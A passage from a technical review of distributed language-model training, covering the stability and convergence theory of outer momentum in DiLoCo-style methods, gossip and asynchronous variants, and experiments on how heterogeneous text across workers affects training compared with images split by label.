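Outer momentum recovered about 60% of what infrequent averaging had lost. A single worker might also get some of this gain, but we can't tell how much from the table.

### When outer momentum is stable

The October 2026 analysis by Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, also starts from one worker. It assumes quadratic losses and SGD inside the rounds. Let λ be the fraction of the remaining distance to the minimum that one round of local steps covers on average. Without noise, training is stable if

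γλ < 2(1 + β)/(1 + 2β)

For β = 0.9, the limit on γλ is 1.36, compared with 3.8 for ordinary server momentum. DiLoCo uses γ = 0.7, so λ can be as high as 1.94. Local steps that approach the minimum without overshooting have λ of at most 1, so the standard settings are safe here.

Noise makes the condition stricter. Each batch has its own curvature, so the noise in a pseudo-gradient grows with the distance from the minimum. The model can then approach the minimum on average while its typical distance from it grows without limit. For small outer steps, W workers keep training stable if

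γκ / ((1 − β)W) < 1

where κ measures the noise in a pseudo-gradient. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 therefore requires ten times as many workers, if nothing else changes. The batch size of each worker also matters. Above a certain threshold, taking more local steps eventually makes training stable. Below it, noise builds up during the round and the number of workers needed can grow exponentially with H.

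Sharma and colleagues tested this on image networks and on language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They made two copies of a model differ slightly, trained both on the same batches and tracked the difference. The results mostly followed the theory. In a small image network, for example, more local steps shrank the difference at batch sizes of 8 and 16 and enlarged it at 1 and 2.

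Extra workers can thus support heavier momentum by averaging out noise, even when they all have the same data. Together with the one-worker results, this means that outer momentum can speed up DiLoCo without correcting for any differences between workers' data. Good performance on uneven data therefore does not by itself show that momentum dealt with the unevenness. Showing that would require evidence that momentum helps more on uneven data than on even data, as Hsu and colleagues found for images.

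### Theorems for server momentum on identical data

Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, prove convergence for server momentum, with SGD inside the rounds. They assume a convex loss with smoothness L, unbiased gradients with variance at most σ², and n workers drawing from the same data. Without momentum, the gap between the loss and its minimum after R rounds is at most, up to a constant factor,

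d²/(ηγRH) + ησ²·max(γ, 1)/n + Lη²σ²H

where η is the local learning rate and d is the starting distance from the optimum. The first term falls as training continues, the second is noise that the workers average out, and the third is drift. Drift occurs here even though the data are identical, because the workers see different batches.

The learning rates must satisfy ηL ≤ 1/4 if γ is at most 1. For larger γ, the condition is ηL(1 + (γ − 1)H) ≤ 1/4, so η must shrink as H grows. A large outer step can compensate for a local learning rate that is too small, but no outer step can compensate for one that is too large.

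With ordinary server momentum, γ/(1 − β) takes the place of γ in these conditions, and there is one more:

ηγβLH/(1 − β)² ≤ 1/16

With DiLoCo's H = 500, γ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, this limits ηL to about 1/500,000. A round would then cover at most 0.1% of the distance to the minimum, even in the steepest direction, so the method would amount to large-batch gradient descent.

Their theorem for Nesterov momentum has looser conditions, requiring only ηL ≤ 1/2 and γ ≤ 1. Without noise, the loss gap falls as 1/(R²H), compared with 1/(RH) for plain averaging, so momentum accelerates convergence across rounds. Momentum does not improve the noise term σd/√(nRH). The theorem covers a version of Nesterov's method whose outer steps grow from round to round, while DiLoCo keeps β and γ fixed.

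Another theorem covers the outer step size γ without momentum. It suggests setting γ above 1 while the model is far from the optimum and below 1 when noise dominates, as it may late in training. On test problems with quadratic losses, the best γ fell from 1.0 to 0.1 as Khaled and colleagues raised the noise. In their language-model runs, which used 150 million to 1 billion parameters and AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging. They call extending the theory to differing data the natural next step.

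### Does language-model training meet the assumptions?

Language-model losses are not convex, so Khaled and colleagues' theorems do not apply directly. Cheng and colleagues' theorem for FedAvg-M allows non-convex losses and arbitrarily different data, but it covers momentum inside the local steps. Even with a matching theorem for server momentum, several of the usual assumptions would still fail.

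The assumption that workers run SGD inside the rounds fails for large language models. The FedAvg-M proof relies on the workers' gradients averaging to the true gradient, but AdamW rescales each worker's gradients before averaging. In the earlier example, the two workers have minima at 1 and −1, and the joint minimum is at −0.5. With exact gradients, each AdamW step has a length of roughly η regardless of the gradient's size. Anywhere between the two minima, one worker moves right by roughly η and the other moves left by roughly η, so the average barely changes. The shared model therefore stays roughly where it is instead of moving to −0.5, even if the workers average after every step.

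Noise reduces this problem. When noise dominates the gradients, AdamW divides by the size of the noise. If the noise is the same size for both workers, their average movement is again zero at −0.5. If worker 2's gradients are twice as noisy, they count half as much and the resting point moves to −0.2. Language-model gradients are noisy, so the noisy case is probably closer to real training, but in that case workers with noisier data have less influence. Muon also transforms each worker's update before averaging, so the same objection applies to MuLoCo.

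One assumption is that gradients are unbiased and the variance of their noise is at most some constant σ². But noise can grow with the distance from the minimum, as in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, and then no single σ² holds everywhere. Language-model training usually clips gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a set limit. This bounds the noise but makes the gradients biased, because the average of clipped gradients is no longer the true gradient.

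The FedAvg-M proof requires local learning rates that shrink as H grows, so that the workers' movement during a round is negligible. In practice the rates do not shrink. Douillard and colleagues used the same local rate of 0.0004 for every H from 50 to 2,000. At H = 500, a parameter whose gradient always had the same sign would move by about 0.2 in one round, and language models usually start with weights of around 0.02.

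Lin and colleagues' gossip theorem allows almost no momentum on a large ring, while Khaled and colleagues' condition allows a larger momentum coefficient β only if ηLH is smaller. In practice, the best β varies between setups. Douillard and colleagues chose 0.9, but Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025) found in *NoLoCo* that 0.3 worked better when they tuned DiLoCo with H = 100, and no theorem predicts either value.

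The assumption that workers have equal weights is easy to relax. When shards differ in size, Douillard and colleagues weight each pseudo-gradient by the number of examples in the worker's shard. If the objective f uses the same weights, the gradients still average to the true gradient, and only the noise term changes. For example, if one worker holds half of the data and 63 others share the rest equally, averaging reduces the noise only about as much as it would with four equal workers.

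DiLoCo normally has full participation, because the same clusters take part in every round. Participation becomes partial when a cluster crashes or the network loses an update. Douillard and colleagues simulated this by dropping updates at random, which caused temporary jumps in perplexity. They also varied the number of workers during training on evenly split data, and found that the final result depended much more on the total computation than on when it was available.

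The FedAvg-M theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but developers want the lowest loss they can get from a fixed amount of text. The bounds also ignore constant factors, which matter here. Sarfi and colleagues report a loss gap of 0.07 between DiLoCo and fully synchronised training, or about 7% in perplexity, and no published bound is precise enough to predict it.

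For eight workers and H = 500, the FedAvg-M bound shows a benefit from extra local steps only after about 4,000·LD/σ² rounds, where D is the initial gap in loss. The main DiLoCo run had 128 rounds, so unless the gradients are very noisy, it ended before the bound shows any benefit.

### Outer momentum without a global buffer

In step 4 of DiLoCo, all workers share one momentum buffer. Sarfi and colleagues prove that the shared model moves in exactly the same way if each worker keeps its own buffer, provided the buffers all start at zero and use the same β. Worker i updates v_i ← βv_i + Δ_i from its own pseudo-gradient and sends Δ_i + βv_i for averaging. The private buffers then average to the global one, as they did for Lin and colleagues' two workers, who averaged fully after every step. The proof relies only on the update being linear, so it holds however different the workers' data are,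 but it requires every worker to take part in every round and the averaging to be exact. In their test, the two versions reached losses of 2.759 and 2.760.

This equivalence motivated Sarfi and colleagues to develop SparseLoCo, which sends less data. Each worker adds its pseudo-gradient to its buffer, sends only the largest few per cent of the entries and keeps the rest for later rounds. The entries it keeps behave much like momentum. When 8 workers sent 3% of the entries with H = 15, the loss was 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues say that their workers' data are homogeneous. With different data, workers might select different entries, and the proof does not cover this because selecting the largest entries is not linear.

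With gossip, the equivalence fails for a different reason. If mixing preserves the average, the average of the workers' models still follows DiLoCo's outer update, but the workers start their local steps from different models. How far apart those models are depends on what the workers' buffers contain.

Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, split the averaging into two parts. One mixes the workers' models in the background while they train, and the other mixes the new pseudo-gradients while they wait. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the spectral gaps of these two mixing steps. With SGD both inside and outside, they show that the average squared distance between two workers is at most

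2η²σ²H·(1 + (1 − ρ₂)/ρ₁)

Averaging the models exactly in the background, without mixing pseudo-gradients, gives ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, so the bound is twice DiLoCo's, but no worker has to wait for the network. In runs with up to a billion parameters, this family of methods used processors much more fully than DiLoCo, and its training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it.

The bound includes gradient noise but no measure of how the workers' data differ, and it leaves out momentum. Each worker keeps its own outer momentum buffer, because synchronising the buffers added too much traffic for what it gained. This could do harm when the workers' data differ. Suppose the two workers above use SGD with a local rate of 0.01 and ten steps per round. With DiLoCo's exact averaging, they settle at −0.466. If they instead average only their models, in the background, each worker's buffer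 settles at ten times its own pseudo-gradient. With DiLoCo's γ and β, each worker then starts every round displaced from the average by seven times its own pseudo-gradient, towards its own minimum. The average settles at −0.235, more than seven times as far from the correct −0.5 as with exact averaging.

*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) proposes a method, GASLoC, that avoids this. A worker's outer pseudo-gradient is the difference between its model at the start of the round and the average of its own and its neighbours' models at the end. Like quasi-global momentum, this includes the pull towards the neighbours, so the momentum buffer decays to zero when the models stop changing. In the example, if each worker gives its own model a weight of 3/4 and the other's 1/4, the models settle at −0.286 and −0.532. Their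 average is −0.409 with or without momentum.

In GASLoC, momentum also speeds up agreement, as in the two-step gossip method. Cagnasso and colleagues prove that on a fixed network, momentum lets the outer step size shrink with the square root of 1/ρ instead of with 1/ρ, where ρ is the spectral gap. Like the other theorems, this one assumes that workers take their local steps with SGD and have identical data. When workers exchange models with randomly chosen partners, it covers only training without momentum. The experiments use AdamW and Nesterov momentum, including with random partners.

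They trained a 134-million-parameter model with 30 local steps per round. The final losses were:

| Method | 8 workers | 16 workers | 32 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| GASLoC, two random partners | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.62 |
| GASLoC, one random partner | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.66 |
| GASLoC, fixed ring | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.81 |
| Earlier gossip method, two random partners | 3.48 | 3.66 | 3.86 |

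With eight workers, exchanging models with one or two partners raises the loss very little. The increase grows with the number of workers, particularly on the fixed ring. Cagnasso and colleagues state that all workers draw from one shared body of text, so these losses measure the effect of incomplete averaging, not the effect of differing data.

Kolehmainen and colleagues' NoLoCo averages workers in random pairs. Its momentum is each worker's last movement, including the pull towards its partner, so it also falls to zero when the models stop moving. Their theorem assumes a quadratic loss, SGD as the inner optimizer and the same data distribution for all workers. Under these assumptions, the models settle around the optimum with a spread proportional to the local learning rate. In their experiments, the spread between workers had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the learning rate.

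NoLoCo usually reached lower perplexity than DiLoCo. For a model with 6.8 billion parameters, NoLoCo's perplexity was 17.5 on Reddit posts and 16.6 on C4, a large collection of web text, compared with 18.0 and 17.3 for DiLoCo. Fully synchronised training did better than both, at 16.1 and 15.7. NoLoCo took an outer step every 50 local steps and DiLoCo every 100, so part of NoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo may come from more frequent updates.

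Each of these models trained on a single dataset, so no run had some workers on Reddit posts and others on web pages. Splitting data between owners would also conflict with NoLoCo's design. NoLoCo divides a model into stages on different machines, and at every step it sends each batch through a randomly chosen copy of each stage. Each copy therefore learns from many workers' data, which helps keep the copies alike. But the intermediate results computed from one worker's text also pass through other workers' machines, which a hospital or company with private records might not be able to allow.

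## What happens when language-model workers train on different text?

In most of the language-model runs described so far, every worker trained on text from the same source. In a smaller group of experiments, each worker trained on a different topic, language or type of document. These experiments show how much harm the differences do, and a few also show whether momentum reduces it.

### DiLoCo on clustered web pages

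Douillard and colleagues ran an early test on the English web pages in C4. They represented each piece of text by the values it produced in the last layer of a pretrained language model. They then used k-means clustering to sort the pieces into eight groups with similar values, and trained each of eight workers on one group. For comparison, they also divided the same text at random.

The model had 150 million parameters. After 24,000 steps of pretraining on the pooled text, each worker trained for 64,000 more. Training on random shards progressed faster at first, but the final perplexity was 15.02 with clustered shards and 15.08 with random ones. Other numbers of workers gave equally close results:

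| Workers | Clustered shards | Random shards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.18 | 15.23 |
| 8 | 15.02 | 15.08 |
| 16 | 14.91 | 15.02 |
| 64 | 14.96 | 14.95 |

A single worker reached 16.23. More workers process more text in total, so only the two figures within a row are comparable, and these differ by less than 1% in every row. Clustering therefore did no measurable harm, but its small lead in three rows could easily be chance.

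With clustered shards, perplexity also rose only slightly when communication was infrequent or unreliable. It was 2.9% higher when the workers averaged every 1,000 steps than when they averaged every 50. When each worker's update had a 50% chance of being dropped in every round, and a worker whose update was dropped continued from its own model, perplexity rose by 2.1%.

Douillard and colleagues also set some entries of each worker's pseudo-gradient to zero before averaging. Zeroing half of the entries raised perplexity by 0.4%, and zeroing three quarters raised it by 1.7%. This is some evidence that sending partial updates, as SparseLoCo does, can work when the workers' data differ, although SparseLoCo chooses the entries by a different rule.

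### How different were the clusters?

The clusters all came from one English web corpus. K-means might separate recipes from football reports, but both use the same grammar and mostly the same common words. No worker had only French text, computer code or hospital notes. The clusters still differed enough to affect training, because the workers' pseudo-gradients were less aligned than with random shards, and less aligned with eight clusters than with four.

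A second limit is that the model spent the first 27% of its training steps on the pooled text. By the time the workers separated, it had learned much of what the clusters have in common. Separate owners can't pool their private text, but they could start from a model trained on public text.

Douillard and colleagues addressed this objection with a run from random initial parameters. They kept the total at 88,000 steps, so the eight workers trained together for longer and the run used about 31% more computation. Despite the extra computation, its final perplexity was about 0.1 worse, a difference of less than 1%. DiLoCo therefore works on these clusters without pooled pretraining, but the run doesn't show what would happen with text that differs more.

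The perplexities are also averages over held-out text from the whole corpus. A model could get worse on one cluster and better on another without changing the average, which would matter to the owner of the first cluster.

### One language per worker

*HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) used text that differed much more. Each of its five workers trained on one language from mC4, a multilingual web corpus: English, German, French, Spanish or Italian. The workers also ran at different speeds, taking between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step, and the server applied each update as soon as it arrived. The fastest worker, which had the English text, supplied 58.2% of all updates, while the two slowest together supplied 12%.

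A slow worker's update is out of date when it arrives, because the shared model has moved since the worker received it. For the two slowest workers, the server had applied an average of 14 and 17 other updates in the meantime. HeLoCo uses the outer momentum m to compensate:

1. When a worker is free, the server sends it x − γβm instead of the shared model x. This is an estimate of where momentum will soon take the model.
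2. The worker takes its local steps and returns its pseudo-gradient.
3. The server compares each tensor in the pseudo-gradient (a weight matrix, for example) with the matching part of m. It computes their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
4. If the cosine is at least 0.2, the server leaves the tensor alone. If it is between 0 and 0.2, the server rotates the tensor towards the momentum and keeps its length. If it is negative, the server removes part of the component that opposes the momentum.
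5. The server applies the corrected update with Nesterov momentum.

The rule can change weakly aligned tensors much more than strongly opposed ones. If a tensor has the same norm as the matching part of the momentum, the constants from Al Asif and colleagues' longer runs change a cosine of 0.1 to about 0.37, but a cosine of −0.6 only to about −0.57.

Al Asif and colleagues compared HeLoCo with two other asynchronous methods. One was Nesterov momentum without any correction. The other was momentum look-ahead, which applies the same momentum correction to the whole update instead of treating each tensor separately. With the unequal speeds above, the final losses were:

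| Method | Same mix of languages for every worker | One language per worker |
|---|---|---|
| HeLoCo | 7.35 | 7.91 |
| Momentum look-ahead | 7.41 | 7.96 |
| Nesterov momentum | 7.89 | 8.29 |

Dividing the text by language raised the loss substantially, unlike dividing C4 into clusters. The increase was 0.40 to 0.56, which corresponds to a perplexity 50% to 75% higher.

However, these 15-million-parameter models were barely trained, with 100 outer updates of 20 local steps each. Guessing at random among the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and a loss of 7.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,700. A model at this stage has probably learned little beyond which tokens are common. Languages differ most in their common tokens, so the harm from splitting by language could be quite different in a well-trained model.

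HeLoCo improved on momentum look-ahead more in German and French than in English, even though English supplied most of the updates and so had the most influence on the momentum. It lowered the loss by 0.02 on English, 0.13 on German and 0.24 on French.

In longer runs, with 300 updates of 80 local steps, Al Asif and colleagues gave each worker one language and tried 13 combinations of worker speeds. HeLoCo's losses ranged from 6.50 to 7.64, and it beat momentum look-ahead in 12 of the 13. Ordinary synchronous DiLoCo, which waits for every worker, reached a loss of 6.62, better than HeLoCo in nine combinations when both trained on the same amount of text. But HeLoCo was faster, and given the same amount of time it was ahead of DiLoCo in 12 of the 13 combinations, by up to 22%.

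The average loss also did not show how individual languages changed. When most workers were slow, the loss on the fastest worker's language started to rise during training while the losses on the slow workers' languages kept falling. Al Asif and colleagues tried letting each worker switch to whichever language had received the least training, which made the results more even. They also tried discarding the slow workers' updates, which lowered the average loss for HeLoCo and momentum look-ahead when several workers were very slow. Both remedies would be hard for separate owners to use, because switching languages requires them to share their text and discarding updates excludes an owner's text from training.

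Al Asif and colleagues compared ways of correcting late updates, but they used outer momentum in every run, so their results don't show whether momentum itself helped with the difference between languages.

### Momentum inside the local steps, with AdamW

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FedACT*, tested two methods that combine FedCM's shared direction with AdamW.

In the first, FedAdamW, each step is an equal blend of the worker's own AdamW direction and the workers' average step from the previous round. The server also averages the workers' estimates of the squared gradient, so all workers scale their steps alike at the start of a round. The second method, FedACT, also multiplies each parameter's blended step by its fresh gradient, where a large positive product means that the two agree. It then doubles the steps for the half of the parameters with the largest products and halves the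 steps for the rest. Each FedACT worker sends two model-sized vectors per round and receives three, whereas plain averaging needs one each way.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-style models on C4 with 20 workers, of which four took part in each round and ran 50 local steps. All the methods in this table use AdamW inside the rounds, and the figures are validation perplexities:

| Method | 60M parameters | 130M parameters | 250M parameters |
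|---|---|---|---|
| Local AdamW with plain averaging | 37.09 | 26.33 | 19.30 |
| SCAFFOLD | 41.53 | 27.44 | 19.71 |
| FedAdamW | 35.64 | 22.82 | 17.95 |
| FedACT | 32.57 | 21.48 | 16.80 |

FedACT's perplexity was 12% to 18% lower than local AdamW's. SCAFFOLD did worse than local AdamW at every model size, by 12% for the smallest model and 2% for the largest. SCAFFOLD's control variates are supposed to cancel the differences between workers' gradients, so this result would be surprising if the workers' text differed much.

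It is unclear whether the workers' text differed in the C4 experiments. Li and colleagues describe Dirichlet splits for their image experiments but do not say how they divided C4, which has no class labels, so the same method would not apply directly. If they divided the text at random, SCAFFOLD had no differences between workers to cancel, and its control variates could only add noise. FedACT's gain would then be a general speed-up, like the gain from outer momentum with a single worker.

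The image experiments, which trained ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10, did vary how uneven the data were. When the data became more uneven, with α falling from 0.6 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 59.7% with local AdamW and from 74.0% to 68.1% with FedACT. FedACT's lead grew from 3.8 points to 8.4, so a shared direction can help more when data are more uneven, at least for images split by label.

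FedACT's convergence theorem does not cover the settings that Li and colleagues used. It assumes full participation and bounded heterogeneity, and it requires the weight on the shared direction to be smaller than the fraction of parameters that get larger steps. Both values are 0.5 in the experiments, and the error bound grows without limit as they approach each other.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama2-7B to follow instructions. They trained only a small set of added parameters, using 20 workers, two of which took part in each round. Perplexity fell from 2.910 before fine-tuning to 2.459 with plain averaging, 2.461 with SCAFFOLD, 2.471 with FedAdamW and 2.454 with FedACT. The choice of method mattered far less than in pretraining, and these small differences may be chance because they used one random seed throughout.

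### When "non-IID" text is not different text

Papers on federated language models do not always use "non-IID" in the same sense as the convergence theorems. For datasets without labels, such as maths or programming problems, *FedMomentum* (2026) treats the whole dataset as a single category, so the Dirichlet distribution determines only how many examples each worker receives. One worker might have 50 problems and another 5,000, but both sets come from the same distribution, so their gradients differ only because of random sampling. The paper describes this as standard practice for unlabelled text.

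Xiao and Liu (2025) point out in *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data* that earlier experiments mostly varied the labels each worker held and ignored differences in the kind of text.

Other studies aren't designed to test uneven data. For example, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a 2025 study of how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size, splits every batch evenly across the workers, so its results are about saving communication.

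### Does momentum help more on uneven text?

Comparing how momentum and plain averaging handle differing text takes four runs, with each method tested on random shards, which give workers similar text, and on clustered shards, which give them different text. Douillard and colleagues report all but plain averaging on random shards. Nesterov momentum beat plain averaging on clustered shards, and DiLoCo, which uses Nesterov momentum, did equally well on clustered and random shards.

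Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran all four in *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models*. They trained Mamba2 models, which keep a running summary of the text, whereas transformers compare each word with the earlier ones. The models had 14.7 million and 20.3 million parameters, and the training text came from six sources in the RedPajama collection: arXiv papers, GitHub code, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and two sets of web pages.

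Each experiment used four workers and four of these sources. In the even case, every worker trained on an equal mix of the four. In the uneven case, each worker trained on a different source, so one might train only on code and another only on Wikipedia. The workers trained with AdamW for 50 rounds of 64, 128 or 256 local steps. Piaseczny and colleagues tested two model sizes, three numbers of local steps and four sets of sources, for a total of 24 configurations in each case, and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

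The table shows the average change in validation perplexity compared with plain averaging, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Same mix for every worker | One source per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov outer momentum, as in DiLoCo | +2.0% | +1.5% |
| FedAdam | +17.2% | +0.6% |
| FedExP | −0.4% | +14.6% |
| SCAFFOLD | +4.0% | −19.4% |
| FedProx | −17.0% | −34.4% |
| FedDyn | −2.2% | −35.4% |

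Outer momentum was slightly worse than plain averaging in both cases, and the half-point difference between the cases is too small to suggest that momentum helped with uneven text. Tuning does not explain this, since Piaseczny and colleagues fixed β at 0.9 and kept the best of eight outer step sizes from 0.1 to 1 for each configuration, while plain averaging had nothing to tune. The large gains that Hsu and colleagues found on unevenly split images did not appear here.

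The uneven text seems to have caused drift, since SCAFFOLD beat plain averaging in 23 of the 24 uneven configurations but did worse in 22 of the 24 even ones. This fits the two-worker example, where SCAFFOLD corrects the resting point and server momentum does not. But Piaseczny and colleagues scaled SCAFFOLD's correction to 1% of its usual size and limited its length. A correction that small would not normally remove much drift, so part of the 19% gain may have another cause.

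The two methods with the largest gains on uneven text limit how far each worker moves from the shared model. FedProx adds a penalty to each worker's loss that grows with its distance from the shared model. FedDyn adds a similar penalty and a correction that each worker carries from round to round. FedProx also gained 17% on even text, which suggests that workers move too far under plain averaging even when their data are alike.

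FedExP does the opposite and takes a larger outer step when the workers' updates disagree. If four updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, it doubles the step. The larger steps made perplexity 14.6% worse on uneven text, although *FedExP* had reported faster training on images. FedAdam's results were closer to those of plain averaging on uneven text than on even text, as might be expected if its per-parameter steps suited workers with different vocabularies, but it didn't beat plain averaging on either.

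The rankings do not carry over well to other studies. In Li and colleagues' C4 runs, the smallest model's perplexity was 69.66 with FedProx, almost double the 37.09 with local AdamW. The strength of FedProx's penalty may explain some of the difference between studies, since Piaseczny and colleagues tried five strengths and kept the best for each configuration.

Piaseczny and colleagues' models were also unlike ordinary language models, since token embeddings made up 87% of the smaller model's parameters. Each worker had only about 7,400 training passages, so it went through its text 3 to 14 times. Under these conditions, methods that restrain workers' updates may do well partly because they reduce overfitting. Piaseczny and colleagues also reset AdamW's running averages every round, whereas DiLoCo's workers keep theirs.

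Nesterov momentum beat plain averaging in Douillard and colleagues' experiments but not here. Differences in setup could explain this, since their model was a transformer about ten times larger, most of their runs began from a pretrained model, and they trained for 128 rounds. Testing the four cases at that scale would be more informative than either result alone.

Server momentum raised accuracy in Reddi and colleagues' Stack Overflow experiments, where each worker trained on one user's posts. Those workers used SGD, so the gain may not carry over to workers that use AdamW.

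### Averaging more often instead

Drift also shrinks if workers take fewer local steps. *Mitigating Non-IID Drift in Zeroth-Order Federated LLM Fine-Tuning with Transferable Sparsity* (Ran, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this practical for fine-tuning with a method called Meerkat, which updates only 0.1% of a model's parameters and uses no outer momentum. A worker measures the loss with a small random change added to those parameters, then again with the same change subtracted. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction as a single number.

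The server knows which random changes each worker used, so each worker sends only one number per step. This reduces communication enough that the workers can average very often, and Ran and colleagues report that frequent averaging reduces the harm from uneven data.

When frequent communication is not possible, a variant of the method identifies the workers with the most unusual data. The server reconstructs each worker's local steps from the numbers it sent and compares the worker's gradients with gradients from the model's original training text. During local training, the comparison score shrinks towards zero for workers with very uneven data and keeps fluctuating for the others. The server limits the unusual workers to one local step per round. These workers resume their data where they stopped, so the method eventually uses all of their text, but much more slowly than the other workers'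 text.

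## Why might text split by source do less harm than images split by label?

When Hsu and colleagues gave workers very different classes of CIFAR-10 images, plain averaging lost about two thirds of the accuracy that pooled training reached. Splitting C4 web pages into clusters by content changed DiLoCo's perplexity by less than 1%. The two experiments differ in the kind of split, the network, the starting point and the optimiser, and any of these could explain the gap. Splitting text can also do harm, since giving each worker a different language raised the loss substantially.

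### Conflict in the output layer

An image classifier's output layer gives every class a score. Suppose there are ten classes, each starts with a probability of 10%, and one worker holds only pictures of cats. That worker can lower its loss by raising the score for "cat" on every input, without using the pictures. At a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the ten constant terms in the output layer takes the probability of "cat" from 10% to 90% in about 120 steps. The loss is then small, so only small gradients reach the earlier layers, and the worker learns little about what cats look like. If ten workers hold one class each and all do the same for their own class, their changes to the constant terms cancel exactly when the server averages them.

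Measurements on a real network fit this account. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and compared the workers' models layer by layer. The models differed most in the deeper layers, especially the classifier.

A language model also has an output layer, with a score for each of perhaps 32,000 tokens. But a worker with recipes and a worker with football reports both need high scores for "the" and the comma. Suppose 80% of each worker's tokens come from a distribution that all workers share, and 20% from an equally concentrated distribution specific to that worker. At the start of training, the gradients of two workers' constant terms then have a cosine of about 0.94. For two of the one-class image workers, the cosine is −0.11. The agreement on text fades once the model has learned the shared frequencies,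 because only the differences then remain in these gradients. By then the workers have made a lot of progress together, and the model can use the preceding words to distinguish a recipe from a football report.

Text loses this advantage when it is split by label. Accuracy on newsgroup posts fell by about 30 points when Lei and colleagues gave each worker mostly one topic. In their test with the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by 22 points, but they froze the language model and trained only a two-layer classifier of about 5.3 million parameters on its outputs. The fall therefore happened entirely in the classifier and does not show how a language model of that size would respond to training on different text. They had also merged nine language tasks into one problem with 23 labels that did not overlap, so a worker with a single label saw only one task and one answer to it.

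The language experiment lies between a split by source and a split by label. If a worker has only German text, many English tokens are never the right answer, just as "lorry" is never the right label for the worker with cats.

### Normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the current batch of images. A worker that has only cat images rescales by the statistics of cats, but the averaged model has to classify all ten classes. Lin and colleagues had each worker compute its own batch statistics and averaged only the learned weights of these layers. Group normalisation avoids the problem by rescaling features within a single image.

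The experiments used four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers in a ring. The first two columns of figures are for quasi-global momentum, and the last is for local Nesterov momentum.

| Network | Quasi-global, α = 10 | Quasi-global, α = 0.1 | Local, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, batch normalisation | 92.65% | 58.16% | 57.19% |
| ResNet-20, group normalisation | 90.18% | 82.78% | 71.86% |
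| ResNet-20, EvoNorm | 91.90% | 82.20% | 77.48% |
| VGG-11, no normalisation | 89.01% | 83.41% | 77.45% |

Batch normalisation worked best on nearly even data but was by far the worst choice on very uneven data. At α = 0.1, switching to group normalisation gained 25 points, more than twice the largest gain from changing the momentum. Quasi-global momentum gained only one point with batch normalisation, so it could not make up for the harm caused by the batch statistics.

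Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which rescales each token's features separately, without using the rest of the batch. This removes one source of harm, but it can't be the main reason clustered text did so well, because the networks without batch statistics still lost 6 to 10 points between α = 10 and α = 0.1. Li and colleagues' image transformer also lost 10 points when its data became more uneven.

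### Starting from a pretrained model

*Where to Begin?* (2022) compares 15 variants of federated optimisation on four benchmarks, starting from random and from pretrained parameters. Starting from pretrained parameters significantly reduced the gap between even and uneven data, and the largest curvature of the loss was consistently smaller there. In the two-worker example, the drift error is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the curvature, so a flatter loss means less drift at a given learning rate.

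Other experiments agree that pretraining helps and that it leaves some of the harm in place:

- In *FedLWS* (2025), plain averaging of a pretrained ResNet-20 still lost accuracy when α fell from 1 to 0.1, from 91.30% to 86.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.77% to 63.98% on CIFAR-100. The paper's own method, in which the server slightly shrinks the weights of each layer, added at most 0.3 points to any of these figures.
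- In *TCT* (2022), a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet did much better than one trained from scratch, but plain averaging still suffered from uneven data. A method that approximates the network by a convex problem came close to pooled training at every degree of unevenness, so the lost accuracy was recoverable.
- In *FedYolo* (2023), larger pretrained transformers lost less to uneven data than smaller ones, compared with centralised training.

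Owners without a suitable public model could first train on synthetic data in one place. *Guiding The Last Layer in Federated Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023) cites a study in which this also improved the federated model.

Pretraining does not seem to explain DiLoCo's results, because runs that began from random parameters or after 12,000 steps of pretraining did almost as well as the main run. Douillard and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of image classification on ImageNet, in which infrequent averaging worked worse without pretraining, even with only eight local steps per round. Pretraining may matter more when the text differs more between workers, because a pretrained model can already tell languages or document types apart.

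### How well the workers' updates agree

If clustered text does little harm because the workers still pull in the same direction, their pseudo-gradients should have high cosines. If k updates have equal length and an average pairwise cosine c, the length of their average is

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

times the length of one update. For eight workers, this is 0.62 if c is 0.3 and 0.35 if c is zero.

Douillard and colleagues found that the length of the averaged pseudo-gradient on clustered text fell as 1/√k, as the formula gives when c is zero. If the individual updates kept roughly the same length, they were therefore nearly at right angles to one another. DiLoCo still worked well, so strong agreement between the updates can't be the explanation. When the server averages updates at right angles, each shrinks to 1/k of its length, but they don't cancel, which happens only when updates are opposed.

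The cosines also rose as the number of local steps per round (H) increased from 250 to 500 to 1,000. Gradient noise probably explains this. Movement in a consistent direction grows in proportion to H, while random movement grows only as √H, so longer rounds make the shared direction easier to distinguish from the noise.

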